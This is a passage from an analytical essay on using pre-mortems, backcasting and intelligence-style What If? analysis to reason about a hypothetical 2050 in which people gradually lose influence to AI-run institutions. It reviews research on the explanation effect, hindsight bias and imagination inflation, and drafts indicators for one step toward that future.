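| Minister's adviser | Rival countries automated faster, and no government dared to fall behind | Unclear | Whether agencies cite rival countries when they ask for exemptions |

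The first four reasons are useful even if 2050 looks nothing like this. They come from people who know how appeals, budgets and contracts work, and an official could act on each of them within a year. In this respect, the exercise works much as it did for the team with the laptop problem.

It works less well as an explanation of the end state. The team can say why the appeals offices failed, but not why elections and strikes failed too, since nobody in the room is responsible for those. If the government held further sessions with electoral officials and unions, each group would explain its own failure, but the separate lists wouldn't show why the failures all happened in the same decade or whether one caused another.

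Nobody can score the answers, either. Gallop and colleagues could because they knew what had happened to the torpedo, and Klein's teams find out within months or years whether their project succeeds. Nobody could fully check the adviser's reason until after the team had retired. The figures in the last column could show by 2030 whether the early steps are happening, but low staffing in 2030 would also fit many other futures.

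Developers of AI agents have run into a similar difficulty. *PreFlect* (2026) describes an agent that criticizes its own plan before carrying it out, and warns that such criticism can become unreliable or overly speculative without something to ground it. It proposes collecting tasks on which the same agent sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, then identifying the planning errors that led to the failures. No such collection exists for disempowerment, because no society has lost its influence to AI. The nearest substitute is probably the record of appeals against earlier automated systems, which could at least show whether officials tend to stop checking a system that is usually right.

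Governments also have reasons to hold these sessions in private. In an Atlantic Council paper on pre-mortems of national security strategy, Miller and Rosenblum (2017) warn that the results could leak to the press or Congress and undermine support for the strategy, and that some participants might use the exercise to water down or delay a plan. Miller and Rosenblum say they have therefore run pre-mortems quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. This may well produce franker answers, but nobody can check later which predicted reasons for failure were right.

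### Outside forces and decisions

The adviser's reason is the only one in the table that is beyond the team's control. Experiments by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer suggest that pre-mortems encourage people to give such reasons. They presented the work as a poster in 2021 and published it in the Academy of Management Proceedings as *Problems with Premortems* (2022).

The three studies and a pilot included 2,345 people: 937 predicted basketball playoffs, 708 predicted fantasy football results, 615 set health goals and 85 solved anagrams. Some participants imagined a bad result and listed at least two reasons for it. Depending on the study, others imagined a good result, imagined a result without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no imagining exercise. Everyone except the participants in the health study earned money for doing well.

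Imagining failure lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. But people who imagined failure also gave more reasons outside their control, such as luck or the weather, and fewer about their own skill or effort. Participants had a chance to improve their results, for example by doing more research or updating a prediction, but the groups did not differ in whether they took it. The teams in the *Premortem light* field test did make fewer errors, perhaps because they were working on a shared plan that they were about to carry out. The studies differ in so many ways that this explanation is only a guess.

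An outside cause such as bad luck may still be the right explanation for a wrong prediction, since people who bet on basketball don't control the players. But if luck decides a result, it should appear about as often in explanations of success as in explanations of failure, so people who leave it out when they imagine winning are probably taking too much credit.

The same tendency could make a backward story about disempowerment favor "competition" and "technology" over decisions, but that depends on who tells the story, because the bias that Gandhi and colleagues describe is self-serving. The government team has a motive to blame suppliers and foreign rivals for the failure of its own plan. An AI company that held the same pre-mortem might blame the race with other companies, and perhaps weak regulation too. A campaigner who had opposed the plan from the start would have the opposite motive,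 and might blame the ministers' decisions even where the ministers had little choice. So a collection of backward stories written mainly by people who build or regulate AI could overstate the role of competition, even if all the writers were honest.

Setting the story in the past may also make decisions seem less deliberate. Research by Burns, Caruso and Bartels suggests that people see the same act as more intentional when it lies in the future than when it lies in the past. In one experiment, 472 people imagined a game in which a stranger chose a selfish, fair or generous die, and the roll determined how much money each of them received. If the finding applies here, a ministry's decision in 2030 to stop hiring will seem less deliberate when an analyst describes it from 2050 than it did in the memo that proposed it. Choosing a die is very different from setting a hiring policy, so the finding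 is only a reason to watch for the effect.

Other experiments complicate the idea that looking back shifts blame outward. *Temporal Perspective and Attributions* reports two studies. In one, participants imagined themselves or someone else succeeding or failing in the past, present or future. In the other, students explained their own exam results, some of them after a delay. Earlier research had disagreed about whether the passage of time makes people blame the person or the situation. These results suggest that time instead affects whether people cite a lasting cause, such as ability, or a temporary one, such as effort on the day. "Competition" is both an outside cause and a lasting one, so an analyst who finds it in every story can't assume that self-serving blame put it there.

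Given this asymmetry, after the team has explained the bad 2050, the leader could ask the same people to explain a good one, in which appeals offices reverse thousands of decisions a year. If they credit the good outcome to the law they wrote and blame the bad one on foreign rivals, at least one list of causes needs rechecking. If foreign rivalry appears in both lists, perhaps because the good 2050 required a treaty, the team has more reason to take it seriously.

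It also helps to ask who responded to the outside force, and when. "Rival countries automated faster" might become "in 2033 the cabinet exempted policing and credit from appeals, and cited rival countries as the reason". The new version may be wrong, but it identifies people who could have refused. Officials in 2026 could write a law that makes such an exemption harder to grant.

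## What explaining an outcome does to belief in it

People who explain how an event could happen tend to end up thinking it more likely, even when they know it is hypothetical. This finding, which goes back to the 1970s, is awkward for anyone who reasons backward from an imagined outcome. An analyst who spends a month explaining how people lost their influence by 2050 may finish more worried without having learned anything about the world.

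### The explanation effect

The explanation effect is the tendency to judge an outcome more likely after explaining how it could occur. Ross, Lepper, Strack and Steinmetz first demonstrated it in 1977. *Multiple Explanation* (Hirt and Markman, 1995) describes their experiment. Participants read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients, then explained in writing why a particular event, such as a suicide or a contribution to the Peace Corps, might have occurred later in a patient's life. Those who had explained an event thought the patient more likely to act that way in the future, even though they knew the event was hypothetical.

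Imagining an outcome may be enough to raise belief in it, even without explaining it. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, had 97 undergraduates imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated his chances higher than those who imagined a Ford victory, and explaining the result as well made no further difference. Carroll's second experiment, with 93 undergraduates, found no effect on predictions of a team's season record, so the effect doesn't appear on every measure.

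Explaining an outcome can give someone good reason to believe in it more. An engineer who works out a new way for a bridge to collapse has learned something and should be more worried about a collapse. But when researchers give everyone the same information and randomly assign them different outcomes to explain, any difference between the groups' beliefs comes from the assignment, not the facts.

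In Hirt and Markman's first study, 307 students read about one successful and one unsuccessful firefighter, including four answers each had given on a test of willingness to take risks. Each firefighter had given two risky answers and two cautious ones, so the evidence showed no relationship between risk-taking and success. Students who explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters then estimated the correlation at 0.65, while those who explained why risk-takers might make worse ones estimated it at −0.17. Students who explained nothing estimated 0.32, presumably because they already thought of firefighting as a job for bold people.

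It is easy to think of good reasons for both views, since firefighters have to enter burning buildings but reckless ones endanger their colleagues. Someone who read only one group's reasons could not have known that the evidence supported neither view. Likewise, every step of a backward story about 2050 can be sensible even if the evidence available in 2026 doesn't favor that story over its opposite.

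The change in belief can also last. Hirt and Markman cite an experiment by Craig Anderson in which people asked to explain a theory remained more confident in it a week later. A government that commissions a story of disempowerment only to stimulate discussion could therefore influence its officials' estimates after the discussion ends.

### How assuming an outcome affects the reading of evidence

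Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed these experiments and proposed a mechanism. To explain an outcome, people temporarily assume it is true and assess how plausibly it accounts for the evidence. While they do this, they think about the problem and evaluate evidence differently, look for different information, and neglect the alternatives. Any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true should therefore raise their confidence in it. If Koehler is right, this includes backcasting, the pre-mortem and any other method that begins by assuming its end state.

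Suppose a city's appeals offices reverse 12 percent of an AI system's decisions in 2027 and 6 percent in 2030. An analyst who has assumed the reference end state will probably conclude that officials have stopped checking, while one who has assumed a well-governed 2050 will probably conclude that the system makes fewer mistakes. The figures fit both explanations, and each analyst may count them as support for the future they assumed.

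What matters is how much better the evidence fits one story than the other. If $H$ is the hypothesis that officials have stopped checking and $E$ is the fall in reversals, then

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}.$$

Say the fall is 80 percent likely if officials have stopped checking ($H$) and 70 percent likely if they haven't. An analyst who gave $H$ a 10 percent chance beforehand should now give it about 11 percent. But someone who has assumed $H$ considers only the 80 percent figure, which looks like strong support. To learn more, the city could have independent reviewers decide a sample of the same cases from the original files.

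Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) review evidence that merely specifying a future event makes people think it more likely, and that this bias is particularly strong if they first imagine or explain the event. So the wording of the reference end state could itself slightly raise a reader's estimate of its likelihood.

Carroll favored a different explanation, the availability heuristic, in which people judge how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind. If that explains the effect, trying to imagine an outcome that is hard to picture should make it seem less likely. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985) tested this in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, using an invented illness. Some participants were given symptoms that were easy to imagine, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others were given harder ones, such as an inflamed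 liver. People who imagined catching the easy version thought they were more likely to get it, while people who tried to imagine the harder version thought they were less likely to get it than people who had only read about it.

Most people can picture soldiers or robots seizing a parliament, but a slow, diffuse loss of control is much harder to picture, such as ten years in which courts sit and people vote without affecting any consequential decision. If Sherman and colleagues' result applies here, explaining a coup could make it seem more likely while explaining gradual disempowerment makes it seem less likely, even if the two are equally probable. Participants who finish an exercise unconcerned may only have struggled to imagine the outcome.

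Asking for too many examples or reasons can also make them hard to think of. Sanna and Schwarz (2004) describe an experiment in which people who recalled six examples of their own assertive behavior rated themselves as more assertive than people who recalled twelve, who had struggled to come up with them. Similarly, in Schwarz (2005), people who recall many of their own risky behaviors judge their risk to be lower than people who recall only a few do. A leader who insists on twenty reasons why an oversight plan failed could leave the team feeling that the plan is fairly safe.

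However, Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) pooled the large literature on such experiments and found that the feeling of ease accounted for only about a third to a half of the effect. Other mechanisms, such as Koehler's, could also contribute in the same exercise.

### Creeping determinism

Creeping determinism is Fischhoff's name for the tendency to see a known outcome as having been more inevitable than it was, a form of what psychologists now usually call hindsight bias. One of the events used in *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (Fischhoff, 1975) was a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Participants read a short passage about the war and judged the probability of four possible outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Fischhoff told one group nothing about the outcome and told each of the other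 four groups that a different one of these outcomes had occurred.

People who were not told an outcome gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those told it had happened gave it 57 percent. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21 and 38 percent. The four informed groups' estimates for the outcomes they had been told add up to about 170 percent, although only one of the outcomes could have occurred. Hearing an outcome also changed which facts in the passage people considered relevant. In two further experiments, people who knew the outcome overestimated both what they would have known without it and what others had known.

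Before running these experiments, Fischhoff pointed to less systematic evidence, including the way people rework the biographies of those they consider deviant until the present diagnosis looks inevitable. An analyst who starts from an imagined 2050 can easily do the same to the 2020s, treating every automated form as an early symptom of disempowerment.

But Fischhoff's participants believed the outcome had happened, whereas someone who backcasts knows it hasn't. In a 1977 study by Slovic and Fischhoff, participants read about scientific experiments and judged how likely a first result was to recur if the researchers repeated the experiment. Some were told that the result had occurred, while others considered what they would conclude if it did. The first group thought the result more likely to recur.

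Creeping determinism probably affects backcasting less than it affects the study of history, because an analyst working backward is more like the people who only supposed the result. But those people also considered the opposite result, which may have protected them from the bias, and backward exercises often leave that step out.

Attempts to replicate these studies have had mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, Chen and colleagues (2021) closely repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and one of Slovic and Fischhoff's with 608, and found hindsight bias in both. The average effect in the Slovic and Fischhoff replication was a moderate 0.40 standard deviations, according to *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, a page from FORRT, which keeps records of replications. But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, failed to reproduce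 Fischhoff's result in a study whose plan they had registered in advance. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three replications of the 1975 paper, two of them as failures. The large samples in the 2021 study are a good reason to think the effect is real, but the failures make the 1975 percentages a poor guide to its size.

Causal model theory, one explanation of the effect, holds that when an outcome surprises people, they look for something earlier that could have caused it. The outcome comes to seem more inevitable if they find a convincing link, and may remain surprising if they don't. People working backward from 2050 search for such links on purpose. If the theory also applies to outcomes that people only suppose, a story should feel more inevitable as its author fills in the steps.

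Adding an uncertain step to a story makes the whole story less likely, however well the step explains the others. If each step in a six-step path has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the full path has only about a 26 percent chance of happening. A seventh step at the same odds lowers this to about 21 percent.

A story that feels inevitable may also lead analysts to stop looking for other causes too early. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) describes hindsight bias as a form of overconfidence in which people underestimate how much they have to learn. An analyst who cannot imagine the 2030s having gone any other way will have little reason to check the story against the ministry's staff records.

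### Imagination inflation

Imagining an event can make a person more confident that it happened, an effect called imagination inflation. Maryanne Garry and colleagues introduced the procedure for testing this in 1996. They asked people how likely it was that various events had happened to them in childhood. Two weeks later, the same people imagined some of these events and then rated the whole list again. Their confidence rose more for the events they had imagined than for the others.

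Critics argued in 2001 that the effect was a statistical artifact called regression toward the mean. People who give an unusually low rating the first time tend to give a higher one the second time, whatever they do in between. Garry and her collaborators replied that the critics' tests were flawed and that the effect was genuine. Regression should raise the ratings of both imagined events and events that people didn't imagine, so comparing the two addresses part of the objection, but only if the ratings started at similar levels.

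Even if imagination inflation is real, it is an effect on memory. *Memory distrust and imagination inflation* (2025) defines it as a rise in confidence that an event "has occurred". A person who pictures breaking a window at age six may later mistake the picture for a memory. Nobody has memories of 2050, so an imagined scene from that year can't be mistaken for one. The experiments on childhood events are therefore not evidence that backcasting inflates belief in an imagined future.

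De Brigard, Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Coming to Grips With the Past*, cite several experiments in which repeatedly imagining a possible future event made people think it more likely. The effect appears to be stronger for emotional events, and disempowerment would presumably be one. Imagining alternatives to past events has the opposite effect. The more often people imagine an alternative to something that really happened, the less plausible that alternative seems to them (summarized in Stanley, Stewart and De Brigard, 2017).

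A backcast describes a future event as though it were past. Participants know the event is still in the future, so an analyst who goes over the same story for weeks will probably come to think the event more likely. No experiment described here tested that directly.

Garcia Jimenez, Mazzoni and D'Argembeau (2023) describe evidence that people believe more strongly in an imagined event in their own future when it fits what they know about their lives. Vividness, familiarity and ease of imagining are also related to belief. Someone can check an imagined job interview against their own career, but hardly anyone knows as much about how a country's courts, budgets and police will develop together. People imagining human disempowerment may instead check the scenario against what they already believe about technology and politics, and the exercise would then tend to strengthen those beliefs.

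| Effect | What the person assumes or learns | What the person judges | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation effect | An outcome is true for the purpose of explaining it | How likely the outcome is | Usually up, but it can go down if the outcome is hard to imagine |
| Creeping determinism | An outcome has really occurred | How likely it was beforehand | Up |
| Imagination inflation | An event from the person's own past happened, for the purpose of imagining it | Whether the event really happened | Up |

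### Whether a pre-mortem works through the explanation effect

A pre-mortem may be useful because of the explanation effect. People tend to be overconfident about their plans. Explaining why a plan failed makes failure seem more likely, and this bias partly offsets their overconfidence. If this is the only effect, the exercise would make the team's confidence more accurate even if every reason they listed were wrong.

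The experiment by Keysor and colleagues doesn't quite fit this argument. Only the students who explained failure differed from the control group, but the explanation effect alone should also have made those who explained success more confident. Perhaps people who have just read a plan have already imagined it working, so explaining its success adds little.

Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) similarly propose that people become overconfident in their answers to general knowledge questions because they rely more on considerations that support the chosen answer than on those that contradict it. When participants wrote down reasons why their answer might be wrong, their confidence became more accurate, while writing reasons in its favor made little difference. A pre-mortem may do the same for a plan by making people look at evidence they had neglected, which would reduce a bias instead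 of adding an opposite one.

Researchers could tell these accounts apart by running pre-mortems on old plans whose results the participants don't know. If explaining failure simply makes it seem likelier, confidence should fall about as much for good plans as for bad ones. If the exercise brings out neglected evidence, confidence should fall further for the bad plans, because there is more evidence against them to find.

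The difference matters most when a plan is better than its team thinks. Suppose that explaining failure always lowers confidence by 20 percentage points, and a team is 90 percent confident in its plan. If such plans succeed 70 percent of the time, the team ends up with the right figure. But if they succeed 95 percent of the time, the team goes from 5 points too low to 25 points too low. A fixed correction helps only when people err in the expected direction and by roughly the expected amount.

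Project planners can look up how often similar projects failed. No such record exists for human disempowerment, and nobody knows whether the people who discuss it overestimate or underestimate the danger. Suppose an analyst gives the reference end state a 10 percent chance and raises this to 30 percent after explaining it. The exercise reduced the error from 30 points to 10 if the right figure was 40 percent, but increased it from 8 points to 28 if the right figure was 2 percent.

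The effect also depends on who takes part. A project team usually starts out believing in its plan, so a pre-mortem pushes against that belief. People who volunteer to write about disempowerment probably already find it fairly likely, and the exercise strengthens their belief. It might be a better corrective for a minister who has never taken the idea seriously, although they may find the outcome hard to imagine and come away more skeptical.

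The reasons participants give can still be useful, but it is sensible to collect everyone's probability estimates before the session and to treat any increase afterward as an effect of the exercise unless someone can name the new fact that justifies it.

### Explaining more than one outcome

Hirt and Markman cite an experiment by Lord, Lepper and Preston in which telling participants to be unbiased failed to improve their judgments, but telling them to consider the opposite worked. Other researchers have used the same technique to reduce the explanation effect, overconfidence and hindsight bias.

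Hirt and Markman tested whether the second outcome had to be the opposite of the first. In their third study, 115 baseball fans read detailed reports on the seven teams in a division of the 1993 major league season. Most then explained how the Montreal Expos had come to win the division, and some went on to explain a win by another team. Finally, everyone estimated the Expos' chance of finishing first.

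| What the fans explained | Average chance they gave the Expos |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 46% |
| An Expos win | 69% |
| An Expos win, then a Cardinals win | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Cubs win | 51% |
| An Expos win, then a win by a team of their choice | 45% |
| An Expos win, then a Marlins win | 64% |

Explaining an Expos win raised fans' estimates of its likelihood by 23 points, and also explaining a win by a second plausible team removed most or all of the increase. Explaining a win by the Marlins, a new team that almost nobody expected to win, barely reduced the increase. Fans who explained a Marlins win also remained about as confident in their predictions for the Expos as fans who had explained only an Expos win.

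Fans who explained how a plausible second team could win also ranked the Philadelphia Phillies higher, although no one had asked them to explain a Phillies win. Hirt and Markman conclude that explaining one plausible alternative makes people realize the result is less predictable than they thought, so they start to consider others. The Phillies won the division. Each group had only about 19 people, so the percentages are rough, but the general result agrees with the firefighter study, where a second explanation brought estimates back to those of students who had explained nothing.

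This suggests that the obvious remedy, having the same people explain a good 2050 after a bad one, may not work. To someone convinced that disempowerment is coming, a world in which appeals offices overturn thousands of AI decisions a year may seem as unlikely as a Marlins victory. Explaining it could leave their belief intact, and perhaps make them feel they have given the other side a fair hearing.

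A better second outcome would be one they already admit could happen. For instance, by 2050 people might have lost their influence over credit and energy but kept it over policing and the courts. Or AI might never have become reliable enough to draft a budget without ministry staff. Both outcomes are incompatible with the reference end state without being its opposite, and for each the analyst would have to explain why some loss of influence stopped or never began.

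The second outcome may not need to be very different from the first. In another study, with 548 students and two fictional high school football teams, Hirt and Markman found that explaining both a close win and a convincing win by the same team also removed the bias in predictions. But the facts these students remembered still favored that team, compared with those remembered by students who had explained nothing. Similarly, an analyst who wrote a mild and a severe version of disempowerment might recover a balanced estimate and still produce a report whose evidence favors one side, and people who read only the report couldn't recover the missing evidence.

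Anderson found that explaining both possible outcomes before seeing any information also reduced the bias, so it may help to ask participants to sketch two or three versions of 2050 before giving them anything to read about AI. Accountability may also help. Hirt and Markman describe a study by Schuette and Fazio in which people showed no bias in assessing evidence when they expected to justify their judgments to others and have them compared with those of experts.

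Asking for many alternatives could undo the benefit. If people judge likelihood partly by how easily examples come to mind, as Sanna and Schwarz argue, someone who struggles to think of ten other versions of 2050 may take the struggle as a sign that there are none. Asking for two or three is probably safer.

Knowing a subject well offers some protection against becoming too confident in an outcome after explaining it, though perhaps not when the outcome is human disempowerment. Among the fans who explained only an Expos win, those who knew more about baseball gave the Expos a lower chance (r = −.41). But baseball fans see hundreds of results a year and can learn from their mistakes. Someone who has studied AI governance for a decade may know a lot about institutions and laws without ever having seen a society lose its influence to AI, or come close and recover.

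Hirt and Markman also measured success by whether a second explanation brought people back to the estimates of a group that had explained nothing. That group gave the Expos a 46 percent chance, but the study doesn't show that 46 percent was right. With disempowerment, a second explanation can be expected, at most, to return analysts to the estimate they would have given before the exercise, which may have been badly wrong.

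## "What If?" analysis in intelligence work

What If? analysis is an intelligence technique that assumes an event has occurred and explains how it came about. So far this is much like a pre-mortem, and the explanation effect presumably applies to it too. The analyst then lists the signs an observer would see if the story were starting to come true, and somebody watches for them. This step could check a story told backward from an imagined 2050 against evidence from earlier years, such as 2027 and 2030, and not only against its author's beliefs.

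### Why intelligence services adopted structured techniques

What If? analysis is one of many structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step procedures for working through an intelligence problem so that colleagues can inspect the reasoning. In a key assumptions check, for example, the analyst writes down each assumption behind a judgment and considers what would follow if it were false. An analyst who works without a structured technique reads the reports, forms a view and writes it up, and readers may see little of how the analyst reached it.

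American agencies took up these techniques after a series of failures. In May 1998, India surprised US intelligence by testing nuclear weapons. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, Admiral David Jeremiah's review of the failure endorsed red teams, groups that argue from an adversary's point of view. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, responded by calling for a system of "subjecting our analysis to contrary views". The CIA's *Strategic Warning* examines Jeremiah's review and four other critiques. The agencies later wrongly judged that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* (Coulthart, 2015) recounts that a 2004 law then required analysts to use structured techniques.

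*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017), a RAND report, describes the techniques as a key part of the agencies' attempts to make analysis more rigorous. They are mainly meant to counter cognitive biases. One is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that fits what one already believes, or to interpret evidence that way. Another is mirror imaging, the assumption that foreign leaders would act as one's own leaders would. Jeremiah thought mirror imaging had contributed to the surprise in 1998, because American officials had expected India's new government to behave as they would have.

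### The steps of a What If? analysis

The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a manual for analysts, presents What If? analysis as a way to challenge a firm belief that something will not happen. Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson give much the same steps in their handbook, *Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis*. The analysis of India's test below is an invented illustration, written with the benefit of hindsight.

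1. Assume the event. Suppose that in February 1998 most analysts think India won't test, because sanctions would cost it too much. The analyst writes, "It is June 1998, and India tested a nuclear weapon last month."
2. Choose a trigger, meaning an event that could have started the sequence. The Bharatiya Janata Party, whose manifesto raises the option of nuclear weapons, wins the coming election.
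3. Argue backward, link by link. Before the test, engineers sealed a device in a shaft. Before that, they prepared the shaft and laid cables to their instruments, and before that the prime minister gave the order. No foreign government objected in time, so the engineers must have hidden the work. They could have learned what to hide in 1995, when American diplomats confronted India with satellite evidence that it was preparing a test.
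4. Look for other paths. In one, Pakistan tests a new missile and India responds.
5. List indicators for each path. An indicator is a sign, chosen in advance, that someone can observe and check again later. On the first path, senior nuclear scientists might all leave their institutes in the same week, or trucks might move around the test site at night.
6. Watch for the indicators and review them at regular intervals.

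The illustration makes the technique look better than it is, because anyone writing it now knows which trigger to choose. The 1995 episode better shows how hard the last two steps are. India prepared for a test that year as well but didn't carry one out. An analyst who relied on activity at the test site would have been right about the preparations in both years but wrong to expect a test in 1995.

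The fourth step is easy to skip once the first path looks convincing. Huber (2025), a former FBI analyst, includes several paths from the start. He picks two variables, such as how organized and how technically skilled an adversary is, and writes a scenario for each of the four combinations. He notes that some indicators could belong to more than one scenario.

High-impact/low-probability analysis is a related technique for events that most analysts consider unlikely. It can also involve paths and indicators, but its focus is on why the event would matter. In the Indian case, the analyst would write mainly about Pakistan's response and the damage to arms control, so that officials could prepare for them. In What If? analysis, the analyst assumes the event is important and concentrates on its causes. That suits an audience that already agrees disempowerment would be bad. But since most people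 in the reference end state live comfortably, some officials might ask what is so terrible about it, and a What If? analysis wouldn't answer that question.

### What its users value

The technique appeals to users mainly because it gets a group to stop arguing about whether something could happen and work out how. If one analyst gives an event a 1 percent chance and another gives it 20 percent, they can argue at length without either learning anything. Once they both assume it has happened, the skeptic can contribute what they know about test sites or budgets without conceding that the event is likely. In Huber's view, the technique reduces bias because it directs attention to what would lead up to the event instead of to the consequences.

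Artner and colleagues describe an example from the National Intelligence Council, which produces analysis drawing on all the US intelligence agencies. Several agencies took part in an exercise that assumed a bad event, which the RAND report doesn't identify. They examined what could trigger it, what could affect its timing, and who might carry it out, against which targets and by what methods. In keeping with the technique, the agencies didn't estimate how likely the event was, but Artner and colleagues thought the resulting document gave strong warning of it.

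If a strong warning doesn't include a probability, readers have to supply their own, which will probably be higher than their estimate before they read it. Analysts can suspend judgment about likelihood during the exercise, but an official dividing a budget between this danger and others has to judge how likely each one is.

Users also value the indicators because they make an assessment easier to check. In *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military*, Gustafson defends structured techniques partly because they force analysts to spell out their reasoning. A commander who knows that an assessment depends on a bridge staying closed can notice when it reopens.

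### Evidence that structured techniques work

Heuer and Pherson concede that no formula always gives the right answer, but they hold that structured techniques can make errors less frequent and less severe. The passage, from the handbook, appears in Sheen (2021), *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis*.

Researchers have done little to test even this. When Artner and colleagues interviewed managers and analysts in 2014, they found no agency that routinely measured how the techniques affected its work. They then ran a small pilot study, reading 63 documents to see which used a structured technique.

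| Documents | Number | Number using a structured technique |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIA intelligence assessments, July 2014 | 29 | 6 |
| National Intelligence Council products, July 2014 | 14 | 4, two of them only in a box or appendix |
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency papers on four issues, 2013 | 20 | 8 |

Documents that used a technique generally considered a wider range of outcomes, while those that didn't mostly assumed that present trends would continue. This benefit is unsurprising, since most of the techniques in the sample were alternative scenarios, and a paper built on alternative scenarios will contain more than one outcome. Artner and colleagues didn't check whether the documents proved accurate. The only What If? analysis they described was the exercise at the National Intelligence Council, so the pilot provides very little evidence about that technique.

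Experiments on structured analytic techniques have had mixed results. In a 2000 study, structured hypothesis testing made military analysts markedly more accurate in one experiment but had little effect in another. In 2004, researchers at MITRE found that analysis of competing hypotheses, which compares several explanations against the same evidence, reduced confirmation bias only among people without a professional intelligence background. In other studies, appointing a devil's advocate sometimes made people more confident in the view they already preferred.

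The psychologist Philip Tetlock's experiments, reported in a 2005 book, are probably the most relevant to What If? analysis because they had people develop scenarios, which made their predictions less accurate. Heuer and Pherson reply that intelligence agencies use scenarios to outline several futures that policymakers may face, not to predict which one will occur. That answers the criticism if readers treat scenarios the same way, but it doesn't help much if a minister takes a vivid account of disempowerment as a forecast.

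Coulthart made what he calls a modest attempt to evaluate 12 core techniques. He argues for trying to improve analysis partly by citing a figure from Tetlock that even the best analysts are accurate less than 35 percent of the time. If this figure is right, there is a lot of room for improvement, but it doesn't show that any particular technique would increase accuracy.

Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence*, make a more basic criticism. They argue that designers of these techniques treat a bias as pushing judgment in only one direction, when most biases have an opposite. A technique that reduces overconfidence can leave analysts underconfident, and nobody can tell when it has gone too far without measuring accuracy. What If? analysis seems especially open to this objection because it is meant to stop analysts from dismissing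 unlikely events but has no step to show when they are taking such events too seriously.

Chang and colleagues also question whether dividing a problem into parts makes judgments more reliable. Each part requires its own judgment, so the procedure could add inconsistency instead of removing it. Two teams that work backward from the same event may choose different triggers and end up watching for entirely different indicators. An agency could easily test this by giving several teams the same event and comparing their lists of indicators.

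### Confirmation bias among national risk analysts

Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts*, report the first published experiment they know of on cognitive bias in this profession. In 2022, they attended a conference in an unnamed European country for the people who had worked on its national risk assessment, which estimates the likelihood and impact of floods, wars, pandemics and other dangers. The 71 analysts who took part in the experiment included over half of those in the country, and the researchers compared them with 118 students in risk-related master's programs.

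Everyone filled in a questionnaire, received about 40 minutes of training, and then filled in a second questionnaire with similar questions. The training consisted of a scripted lecture on biases and a group exercise that used NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* to show how confirmation bias can lead to disaster. In both questionnaires, participants had to choose evidence for testing a hypothesis. They scored 0 on a question if they chose evidence that could prove the hypothesis wrong and 1 if they chose evidence that could only support it. Only some of the questions concerned national risks.

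The analysts showed less confirmation bias than the students on both types of question. The researchers had expected this for national risks but not for other subjects. After training, bias fell by a similar amount in both groups ($F(1,169) = 20.7$, $p < .001$), but it remained substantial. Even after training, the analysts' average score was above 0.35 on every measure, and the students' was above 0.45.

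Both groups also thought they were less biased than the average person. These beliefs had no detectable relationship to how much confirmation bias participants showed. So when analysts say they were careful not to favor their own scenario, this is poor evidence that they succeeded.

No control group took both questionnaires without the training, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. Only 56 of the 71 analysts completed both questionnaires, mostly because others had to work during one of the sessions. The analysts took the second questionnaire soon after the training, and nobody checked whether they made better forecasts afterward. Heerma van Voss and colleagues cite other research in which such training improved decisions outside the classroom, but their experiment doesn't show this.

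The study tested training, not What If? analysis, but it measured a skill the technique depends on. Choosing an indicator means deciding what evidence to look for, and analysts who have assumed disempowerment may look only for signs their own story predicts.

### Three indicators for one link of the reference end state

In the reference end state, courts still operate but can't get a consequential decision changed. One step toward that future might come in 2036, when a court rules that an AI-run benefits agency has unlawfully cut the payments of 200,000 people but lets the cuts stand because the agency can't pay anyone without the AI.

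Working backward, the analyst infers that the agency must have convinced the court that suspending the AI system would stop all payments. Before that, the last employees who could run payments without the AI system must have left, and nobody had built a second system. Earlier still, parliament must have dropped a rule requiring the agency to keep a backup. The trigger could be a budget crisis in 2031, after the agency had spent several years paying for a backup it had not needed.

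Like any evidence, an indicator is useful to the extent that it fits this story better than a rival one. Here the rival is a future in which benefits are just as automated but people can still get decisions changed.

| Indicator | If the link is forming | If people keep their influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI systems decide a growing share of claims | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| The agency stops holding drills in which staff pay claims without the AI system | Likely | Possible, if it has a second system |
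| Courts leave unlawful decisions in force, and the agency still hasn't corrected them two years later | Likely, but late | Rare |

The share of claims that AI decides is the easiest of these indicators to measure but the least useful, because it would rise in both futures. An analyst who reported it every year as a sign of disempowerment would mostly be tracking the agency's adoption of software.

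The end of the drills is more informative but still ambiguous. An agency might abandon them because it had installed an independent second system that could take over within a day. Or parliament might have given courts the power to change the rules that the AI system applies, so nobody would need to switch it off. Before treating the missing drills as a warning, the analyst would have to find out what, if anything, had replaced them.

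The court indicator needs its two-year condition because American courts already leave some unlawful regulations in force while an agency fixes them, when striking them down at once would cause too much disruption. People can keep their influence under that practice, provided the agency does fix the regulation. If the agency repeatedly fails and the court takes no further action, it is much harder to argue that the court still has any power over the agency.

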